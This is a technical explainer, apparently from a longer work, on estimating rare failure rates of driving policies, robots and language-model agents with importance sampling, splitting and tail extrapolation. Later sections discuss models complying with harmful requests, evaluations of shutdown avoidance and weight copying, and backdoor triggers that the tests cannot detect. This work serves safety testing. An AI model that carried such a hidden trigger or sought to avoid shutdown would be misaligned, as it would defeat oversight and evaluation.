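A tester who had used only KING would have seen no collisions from AIM-BEV. If KING's set also had 100 scenarios, the rule of three would seem to give an upper bound of 3%, but ScenePilot's scenarios caused collisions at five times that rate. Neither figure estimates the collision rate on the road. The rule of three requires independent draws from the base distribution, and each step of a search depends on the results of earlier steps. Importance sampling can estimate the road rate, but only by keeping track of how much it has changed each probability.

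A search is also limited to the scenarios in its search space. STRIVE moves only cars and trucks, so it would never find the child, however long it ran. Even within that space, a search guided by miss distance can overlook an isolated failure. Suppose a software fault delays a policy's braking only when the child steps out between 11.0 and 11.2 metres ahead. At all other distances the policy brakes correctly, and the miss distance shrinks smoothly as she steps out closer to the car. The search will follow that trend towards four metres and may never test the range where the fault occurs.

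Testers can measure how good a search is by planting faults like this one in copies of the policy and counting how many it finds. The result applies only to faults of the kind they planted. Reserving some rollouts for ordinary sampling also helps. With 100,000 rollouts, a tester could use 70,000 for the search and 30,000 for independent draws from the base distribution. If neither turns up a failure, the ordinary rollouts show that the policy fails in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 simulated passes, and the 70,000 search rollouts don't lower that bound.

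## Turning found failures into probabilities with importance sampling

Once a tester has made collisions common, their rate in the rollouts no longer matches the real rate. Importance sampling recovers the real rate. The tester draws rollouts from a proposal distribution q, which produces dangerous events often, and multiplies each failure by an importance weight that corrects for how much more or less likely q made it.

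### Weighting each failure

Let p be the base distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if rollout x ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(x) · I(x) over all possible rollouts. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

This is now an average over rollouts drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it from N of them:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

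The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

In the van example, the child steps out in 1 pass in 10,000 and the policy hits her in one in ten of those passes, so μ is 1 in 100,000. Suppose the tester makes her step out in half of the rollouts. Each rollout in which she steps out then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 50 of 1,000 rollouts end in a collision, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. Its relative error is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about five million rollouts to match that.

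The best possible proposal is

q*(x) = p(x) · I(x) / μ

Every rollout drawn from q* fails and has a weight of exactly μ, so a single rollout would give μ with no error. But to write q* down, the tester would need to know which rollouts fail and the value of μ, which is what they are trying to estimate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) calls sampling from q* "de facto impossible". Practical methods try to approximate q* instead.

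He and colleagues note that the best proposal changes when the same scenario fails only some of the time. If scenario c fails with probability r(c), the best proposal is proportional to p(c) · √r(c). Relative to p(c), a scenario that fails 1% of the time should therefore be sampled a tenth as often as one that always fails, rather than a hundredth as often.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal in rounds.

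1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as the average gap between cars, and start from the base distribution.
2. Draw a batch of rollouts and rank them by danger.
3. Keep the most dangerous share, say 10%. If more than 10% are already failures, keep all the failures.
4. Weight each of these by p/q, and find the settings that would make the weighted rollouts most probable.
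5. Repeat from step 2 with the new settings until failures are common. Then draw a fresh set and compute the weighted estimate.

The name comes from step 4, which minimises the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the ideal proposal and the chosen family. The weights in that step steer the proposal towards the likelier failures instead of the most extreme ones.

In the guidance example, the merging cars' time to collision has a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1. If anything below 1 second counts as a failure, about 1 merge in 32,000 fails. The adjustable setting is the mean. In the first batch of 1,000 rollouts, the worst 10% fall below 3.7 seconds and average about 3.2, so the mean moves to 3.2. The second round moves it to about 1.7 and the third to about 0.8, where more than half of the merges fail. A final 1,000 rollouts then give an estimate of the failure rate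 with a relative error of about 7%. This takes 4,000 rollouts in total, while ordinary sampling would need about seven million to reach the same accuracy.

This works so well because there is only one dimension and one way to fail. When failures are spread thinly across many kinds of situations, the learned proposal may be hardly better than ordinary sampling. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit for tests of language models.

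### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no weights at all. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities:

P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level)

Suppose a child is near the van in one pass in ten. She may then walk behind it, turn towards the road, step out and be hit by the car, and each of these steps follows the previous one in one case in ten. The tester runs 1,000 ordinary rollouts and keeps the hundred or so with a child near the van. The program makes ten copies of each from the moment it reached that step and continues every copy with fresh random noise. About a hundred of the copies reach the next step, and the program repeats the process until the collision. After 5,000 rollouts, multiplying the fractions that reached each of the five steps gives a collision probability of about 1 in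 100,000 per pass, with a relative error of at least 21%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million rollouts to get the error down to 21%.

This suits world models because every continuation comes from the model and nobody has to calculate how probable it was. The model must be able to stop and resume, which it can do between chunks if it generates chunk by chunk, but not if it produces the whole clip at once.

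The real error is larger than 21% because copies of the same rollout share their early steps. If all the survivors at the last level descend from two or three original rollouts, the tester has explored very little. The estimate can also leave out dangers that bypass the levels, such as a child who jumps out of the van's side door and never walks behind it.

### A missed failure mode

Suppose a policy can hit a pedestrian in two ways. Low sun dazzles its camera in 1 pass in a million, and an opening van door confuses it in 9 passes in a million, so the true failure rate is 10 in a million. The tester's proposal produces the sun failure in half of all rollouts and never produces the door failure.

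After 1,000 rollouts the tester has about 500 sun failures, each with a weight of 2 in a million. The estimate is 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. Its apparent relative error is

√(0.5 / (0.5 × 1,000)) ≈ 3%

The tester calculates that error from the spread of the results, and the door does not appear in those results. More rollouts from the same proposal would shrink the apparent error further without changing the estimate.

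The standard precaution is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the rollouts from the base distribution p. If that share is 10%, the proposal becomes 0.9q + 0.1p. No weight can then exceed 10, because the proposal gives every rollout at least a tenth of its probability under p. The estimate is also unbiased again, because the mixture can sample the door failure.

Only about 100 of the 1,000 rollouts are ordinary, and the chance that they include a door failure is 0.09%. If they do include one, its weight is 10 and the estimate jumps to about 1%, which is a thousand times too high. If 10,000 testers ran this experiment, about 9,991 would report 1 in a million and nine would report about 1%. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that the average of these reports would be correct.

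Defensive mixing therefore controls the size of the weights but does little to find failures that the proposal misses. On average, it would take about 1.1 million rollouts to see one door failure. The 100 ordinary rollouts do show, by the rule of three, that the failures the proposal misses have a total probability below about 3%. A tester who wants to find the door failure is better off running several different searches and building the proposal from all the failures they find.

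### Proposals with a guarantee

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that this kind of error can stay hidden. In their theorem, the input is a single normally distributed number, and the system fails if the number is very high or very low. If the proposal is centred on the high failures, the estimate settles on the probability of the high failures alone, while the apparent error remains reasonable.

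They then tested standard methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions and probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, although its estimated error was below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but a tester would have to know that one wasn't enough.

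Their remedy relies on dominating points, each of which is the most likely failure in its part of the failure region. A proposal distribution with a bell curve centered on every dominating point is provably efficient for normally distributed inputs, so the problem is finding them all when the failure region is unknown. Arief and colleagues assume that danger is monotone, meaning that if one set of conditions causes a failure, any set that is more extreme in every respect does too. Any set that is milder in every respect than a known safe one is therefore also safe.

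The method first collects safe and failing examples by any available means. It marks as safe only the cases that the safe examples guarantee are safe, and treats everything else as failure. A neural network smooths the boundary of this enlarged failure region, always erring towards failure, and an optimiser finds the region's dominating points. The weighted estimate is an upper bound on the failure rate. Poor examples make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

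Smoothing saves a lot of computation. In a test where a car follows another through 15 random changes of acceleration, smoothing the region cut the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Ordinary sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs of that test.

The guarantee applies to a street only if monotonicity holds, which is doubtful for the child. A child who runs faster may clear the car's path before the car arrives. The software fault imagined in the last section, which delayed braking only when the child was between 11.0 and 11.2 metres ahead, also violates monotonicity, since the policy still avoids a collision when she is closer. The method would mark that fault as safe. Arief and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for such cases, but suggest that a suitable transformation of the inputs might restore monotonicity.

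### When a few weights outweigh the rest

A rollout involves many random draws, and its weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all of them. Products of many uneven factors vary enormously. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with variance σ², the effective sample size of N rollouts is about N · e^(−σ²). Suppose a proposal modestly alters each of 100 steps, so that each step's log-weight has a variance of 0.1. The variances add up to 10, and e^(−10) is about 1 in 22,000, so a million rollouts have an effective sample size of about 45.

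The typical weight in this example is about 0.007, but the true average is 1 because of a few huge weights that a small sample is unlikely to include. A tester can therefore detect the collapse by averaging the weights of all the rollouts, including the safe ones, and checking whether the result is close to 1. The same check would not reveal the missed van door, because the weights in that example average almost exactly 1.

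A low effective sample size means the weighted sample may be unreliable for general use, but the precision of a failure estimate depends on how much the weights vary among the failures. He and colleagues had an effective sample size of only 12.44 in their 50 trials of a robot arm picking up a banana. Yet their 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate, 6.2% to 16.7%, implies a relative error of about 24%, compared with about 40% for 50 ordinary trials.

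The main remedy is to alter fewer steps, because an unaltered step has a ratio of 1. If the proposal changed only five of the 100 steps, the variance would be 0.5, and the effective sample size would be about 61% of the actual size. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to traffic by making sparse adversarial changes to otherwise ordinary driving.

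### Why generated video is hard to weight

To compute a weight, the tester needs the rollout's probability under both p and q. If the model generates tokens, the tester can compute each probability directly by multiplying the token probabilities. But a few seconds of video can take thousands of tokens, and a proposal that changes the probabilities of many of them causes weight collapse.

A diffusion model doesn't output the probability of the clip it generates. Many different sequences of noise can lead to the same clip, and its probability combines all of them. There are ways to calculate it, but they take a lot of computation for video with millions of pixel values, and small errors in the log-probability become large errors in the importance weight.

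Real guidance samples only roughly from the tilted distribution described earlier. If it sampled exactly, p would cancel, and a rollout's weight could be computed from its danger score alone. Using those weights with real guidance would leave the difference between the two distributions uncorrected.

The practical solution is to alter only things whose probabilities are easy to write down. Split a rollout into a few scenario parameters c, such as starting positions and the moment the child steps out, and everything else, z, which the model generates as usual. Then

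w = [p(c) · p(z | c)] / [q(c) · p(z | c)] = p(c)/q(c)

The difficult part of the importance weight cancels, however complicated the model is. O'Kelly et al. applied this approach to starting conditions and the settings of a driver model. He et al. weighted terrain, pushes and object positions, so they did not need the probability of a robot's actions.

This approach has two limitations. It requires p(c), the real frequency of the chosen conditions, which is rarely known for a text prompt. Nobody knows, for example, what share of ordinary clips corresponds to "a child steps out from behind a van". The proposal also can't remove the rarity that comes from z, the model's own noise. If that noise determines whether the child appears, choosing streets near schools will help, but her appearance will still be rare on those streets.

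A tester can also draw a diffusion model's starting noise from a proposal distribution, if the rest of the sampling is deterministic. The model's original noise distribution is simple and known, so the weights are easy to calculate. The optimised noise in *StressDream* can't be weighted this way, because the optimiser returns one favourable choice instead of sampling from a known distribution. A proposal that shifts the noise in many directions at once will again leave a few samples with nearly all the weight.

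### Highway tests in 2018

O'Kelly and colleagues ran one of the first large trials of the cross-entropy method on a complete driving system. They simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California, with one vehicle under test and five others controlled by a neural network that imitated recorded drivers. The proposal distribution could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 numbers in the network's final layer. They kept the proposal close to the base distribution to avoid unstable importance weights.

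A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The estimates below are for a policy that drives by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

| Method | Dangerous runs per million, threshold 0.14 | Dangerous runs per million, threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Ordinary sampling, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14 | 1,850 ± 136 |
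| Cross-entropy method, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method cut the variance by a factor of about 2.5 for the rarer event but gave no benefit for the more common one. Overall, O'Kelly and colleagues report that it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

The table also leaves out the runs used to learn the proposal, which totaled 100 rounds of 5,000 in these experiments. Ordinary sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a relative error of about 37% for the rarer event, slightly better than the method's 45%. Learning took fewer runs for a policy that drives by camera, at 20 rounds of 1,000, and the proposal then produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs.

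The learned proposal was itself informative, as it boxed in the tested car and sped up the vehicles behind it by about 20%. Because each dangerous run came with its probability in ordinary traffic, engineers could also rank the failures by how likely they were.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Five years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported gains in the thousands in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to control when a nearby vehicle should act dangerously, and with what probability. The rest of the time that vehicle behaved as in recorded traffic, as all the other vehicles did throughout.

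Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost none of the training data is relevant to crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical moments and connects the critical ones, so the reward at the end of a run passes back only through the critical moments. In the basic highway test, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. The reward was based on the variance of the weighted estimate, so a higher reward meant a more precise test.

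That basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway.

| | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per run, unweighted | 1.58 in 10 million | 3.21 in 1,000 |
| Runs needed for a 90% interval of ±30% | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

The trained traffic caused crashes 20,000 times as often, but the test was only about 2,100 times faster because the crashes had uneven weights. The 91,000 runs produced about 290 crashes, which gave the same precision as about 30 equally weighted ones would have.

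This result is convincing because Feng and colleagues also ran the ordinary simulation about 234 million times. The weighted crash rate agreed with the ordinary simulation's, as did the breakdown by crash type and impact speed. If the weighted estimate had missed a large failure mode, the two sets of results would have differed.

In one version of the method, the network learned only from traffic it controlled itself. The crash rate rose steadily during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. The version that worked collected its training data with a fixed set of behaviours instead.

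The researchers also drove a real Lincoln sedan on two test tracks, feeding virtual traffic into its sensors. They needed about 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same ±30% precision, roughly 100,000 times fewer than they calculated for ordinary traffic. These are the paper's most striking results and its least well checked, because nobody could do the 20 million or so ordinary runs needed for comparison. If the trained traffic doesn't provoke a particular kind of failure, that failure would be very unlikely to appear in 156 runs.

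The tests varied only vehicle behaviour and road layout. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the approach to weather, which would require data on how often each condition occurs.

### A risk model for a walking robot

The same idea works with a learned risk score, as in the tests of the four-legged robot that failed in 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. The score comes from a predictor that He and colleagues call a "criticality world model", though it doesn't generate futures. It takes the robot's current state and a possible bump or dip in the ground, and returns a score for how likely a failure is.

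At each step, the program scores 10,000 combinations of the bump's distance, sideways position, radius and height. If the highest score is above 0.3, the program picks a bump with probability proportional to its score, except for 1% of choices, which it makes uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks uniformly, which leaves the weight unchanged. A check on the rollout's accumulated weight can also switch the program back to uniform choices. Switching doesn't bias the estimate, because the program records the probabilities it actually used.

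Each failure rate comes from about 120,000 weighted rollouts. The same number of ordinary rollouts would have contained about 43 failures of the original policy. Sampling from the proposal produced at least 681, because the original policy failed in 681 runs where the improved system, given the same random seed, succeeded. The reverse happened in 335 runs. These counts can't be converted into failure rates without the weights.

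The improved rate of 1.5 in 10,000 applies to this artificial terrain, not to any real hillside, because the base distribution is uniform over the 10,000 bumps. The same risk model also determined which situations the robot trained on, when the backup policy took over, and which situations were tested. If the model gives some kind of failure a low score, the robot gets little training on it, no help from the backup, and few tests that would reveal it.

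### Certifying a set of starting positions

An estimate with an error bar isn't yet a guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence. They start with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model says are safe, look for the part where a better simulator disagrees, and sample that part more heavily in a defensive mixture. With confidence 1 − β,

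μ ≤ estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight.

The last term accounts for failures the proposal may have missed. For the sun and the van door, with 1,000 rollouts, W = 10 and 95% confidence, it comes to 8.6%. The naive estimate was 1 in a million, give or take 3%, so the bound is almost 90,000 times higher. Such a high bound is justified because 1,000 such rollouts could have missed a large failure mode.

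Dietrich and colleagues' examples involve much more common failures. In one, a car must brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking of 8 m/s², but the better one allowed only 3 m/s², and 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions ended in a collision. The gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N with weighting and 1/√N with ordinary sampling.

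The other example was a small drone that had to stay between two heights. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the weighted bound on its failure rate was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. Some failures lay outside the region the researchers had marked as dangerous, but 85% of the runs were ordinary and could still include them.

For very rare failures, the bound loses its advantage over ordinary sampling. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 8.6 · W/N, and W is always at least 1, whereas ordinary runs with no failures give a bound of 3/N. To certify a rate below 1 in 100,000, the weighted method therefore needs at least 860,000 runs, while ordinary sampling needs 300,000 with no failures. Certifying that rate with fewer runs requires an assumption about where failures can lie, such as the monotonicity that Arief and colleagues use.

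### Errors that the weights leave in place

All these estimates converge on the failure rate under p, and in a test with a world model, p is the model's distribution over rollouts. If the model makes the child 100 times too rare, the numerator of every weight is 100 times too small, and so is the estimate. A better proposal would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

Weights can correct a wrong event frequency in the model when better data exist. If the model puts the chance that the child steps out at 1 in 10,000 and street records show 2 in 10,000, the tester can double the weight of every rollout in which she steps out, without rerunning any. This works for frequencies that the tester controls and that someone has measured.

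For everything else, someone has to compare the model itself with reality. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports that its learned model of traffic at a roundabout produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with a real rate of 1.21. The simulated mix of crash types and severities was also close to the mix in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence about human drivers at one roundabout, but it doesn't show how they would react to an unfamiliar driving policy.

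Importance weights cannot correct for crashes that the world model turns into safe endings. Suppose a policy hits the child in 1 pass in 100,000, but the world model shows the collision in only a tenth of those cases and a last-moment stop in the rest. The weighted estimate will be 1 in a million, as low as when the proposal missed the van door. Ordinary rollouts would eventually have included the van door failure, but here they would give the same wrong estimate because they come from the same model.

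## Estimating rare behaviour of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as by running commands, editing files or sending email. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will delete the wrong database has the same sampling problem as a tester waiting for the child behind the van. But the developer samples from the agent itself, whereas the tester relies on a model of the street that may be wrong, so a deletion in a rollout shows how the agent really behaves in that situation.

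The developer can also compute the exact probability of an output. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (here a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Importance weights are therefore easy to compute for language models, though they are hard to compute for generated video.

Importance weights, which are so hard to compute for generated video, are therefore easy to compute here.

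The agent's environment is still a simulation. The developer has to supply the files, web pages and replies from other programs, and a mock database may lack whatever would trigger a failure in real use. Most research so far avoids this problem by studying single answers to a prompt.

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, because a given input causes it only occasionally, or both:

failure rate = Σ p(x) · p(failure | x)

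where the sum runs over all inputs x. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means about one failure a day.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to bypass safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

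A program classified the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. Its false-flag rate on Olmo's answers must be lower than that, because 82% of the requests never got a flag. If the rate is the same for every request, it is at most about 1 in 50,000. The rate on Llama's answers could be higher, so the gap between the two models is less certain than it looks.

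### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(failure | x) the elicitation probability of a query x. They measure it for a modest set of queries and forecast the highest value in a much larger set. To do this, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score is then nearly a straight line:

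ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The worst of n queries should be at about the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The value of −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, for the worst of 100,000.

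In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since forecasts within a factor of ten are wrong by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 on average. Forecasts improved with larger test sets, and those that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

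A second experiment is closer to the behaviour of agents. It used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere, and varied the developer's standing instructions to the model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it has tools.

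The forecast assumes that the tail has the same shape beyond the observed data. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply nine times out of ten. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reflect the phrase's effect. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about two such queries. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six.

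They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This may be the weaker assumption, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a query can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Steering the model and reweighting its answers

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by sampling from a proposal distribution in which the failure is more common, then weighting the samples to correct for the change. Angell and colleagues created their proposal distribution with activation steering. They averaged the network's internal activations separately over harmful and safe examples, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. To keep the importance weights from collapsing, their method can steer only the first tokens of an answer and then switch back to the original model, so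 every later token has a probability ratio of 1.

The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, where ordinary sampling would yield only 0.05 harmful answers on average. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But it needs examples of the bad behaviour to find the steering direction, and the developer may have none for a one-in-a-billion failure.

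Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, remove that requirement. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. Training adjusts the copy to increase

S − λR

S rewards progress towards the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, S is the average log-probability of that word over all steps of the output. R is a penalty that adds up how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Without this penalty, the copy might learn to produce the word in one or two ways that the original would hardly ever use. The likelier ways would then have too few samples, with enormous weights.

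The program adjusts λ during training. It raises λ to hold the copy closer to the original when the effective sample size falls below a target, and lowers λ when the effective sample size rises above that target. After 300 rounds of 128 outputs each, the researchers freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and weight them.

### Checking estimates of one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of the events, a given token appears somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. For these, ordinary outputs give the true probability with little effort. At each step, the program records the probability that the target v comes next, unless v has already appeared, and adds these up:

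Σ p(v | tokens so far) · [1 if v has not yet appeared, otherwise 0]

The average of this sum over ordinary outputs is the probability of the event. Every output contributes to the average, even if the target never appears. Estimating the probability of these events therefore doesn't require importance sampling, so they are useful for checking that method. There is no such shortcut for estimating the probability that an agent deletes a database.

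Yang and colleagues asked how many samples it takes for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and ordinary sampling about 92 million. The figure for ordinary sampling follows from the rule of three, because ordinary sampling meets this standard once it has a 95% chance of producing the event at least once.

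That is 84,000 times fewer samples, but training the copy also takes computing time. With training included, the gain was about 950-fold, and it stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level and output length tested for events in this range. After training, even 128 samples were enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a million. For events between one in a billion and one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15.

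The gains were smaller for combinations of words, and for common events the training wasn't worth its cost.

| Words in a ten-token output | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Gain with training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| "the", "was", "village", in that order | 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
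| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

The last event is more common than the one above it but took more samples, because the copy has to cover every possible order. Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small on comparable single-token events.

### From words to actions

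An agent's environment does not make the importance weights harder to compute. A simulated file system responds to a given command with the same probabilities whichever model sent it, so those probabilities cancel and the weights depend only on the probabilities of the agent's own tokens.

But an agent can easily write thousands of tokens on one task. The copy would then have to stay much closer to the original, or differ from it at only a few points, to keep the weights from collapsing.

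The developer also has to find a suitable S. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary condition when the whole event is too complicated. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, S could reward issuing the delete command, and the final count would include only the runs in which the agent had also gained the permissions. But S can be too narrow. If it rewards one delete command and the agent usually destroys data by overwriting files, the estimate will be too low, even though the weights may look stable. This is the same problem as in the missed van door example, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't rule it out.

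### Using the network's internals

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare output without producing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called the general task low-probability estimation. They estimated how often a model that always chooses its most likely next token would output a particular target token on random inputs. To find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

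Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs leading to the target. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, records the vector of numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. It does this for a set of ordinary inputs and splits each vector into a part that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

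Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton still see a case for using a model's internals, because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is too hard to find. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

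Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same small models, which have one to four layers. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the models' internal vectors, with levels based on how close the target token's score is to exceeding the highest score among the other tokens. They found that the input searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

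Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Quadratic logit decomposition did better than the splitting method under this score, but splitting did at least as well under scores that penalise both errors equally. A developer deciding whether to release an agent may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. With either method, some of the artificial vectors may not correspond to any text a user could type.

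*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no samples. It starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change the distribution's averages, correlations and some finer details of its shape. With as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. But the networks were simple, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Extending the method to trained networks is an open problem, so nobody can yet use it on an agent.

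### Failures that cluster

Rare failures may be easier to find if they have something in common. Kim and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when a recipe had one part water, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason.

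The cross-entropy method can learn to sample such values more often, and it needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. Its estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

The study's title refers to "five nines", or one failure in 100,000, but most of the failure rates the study measured were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Kim and colleagues left out cases with too few failures to measure. They also took a majority vote over several answers, which removes random mistakes and makes clusters stand out more. It is unknown whether the much rarer failures of agents cluster in the same way.

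If failures cluster on particular inputs, a test that misses those inputs will greatly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose 2/7 is one of 20 equally common fractions and accounts for about 80% of failures. A tester who happened to use only the other 19 would measure about a fifth of the true failure rate.

### Hidden triggers

All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. An estimate of how often an agent deletes a database gives no information about how often it emails customer records to a stranger. A developer could instead ask another model to flag anything catastrophic, but that model's false-alarm rate would need to be well below the failure rate, which is hard to achieve when the failure rate is one in a billion.

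A deeper problem is that both methods can miss a failure triggered by a rare input. Suppose an agent behaves well unless its input contains a particular five-token code, and no test query contains that code. Tail extrapolation will miss the failure because it relies on the ten worst queries, which carry no trace of the code. Iterative Unalignment keeps the input fixed, so it does not show what happens when the code appears. Its altered copy may produce the harmful output without the code, but the importance weights will then correctly reduce the estimate to the original model's tiny probability of doing so.

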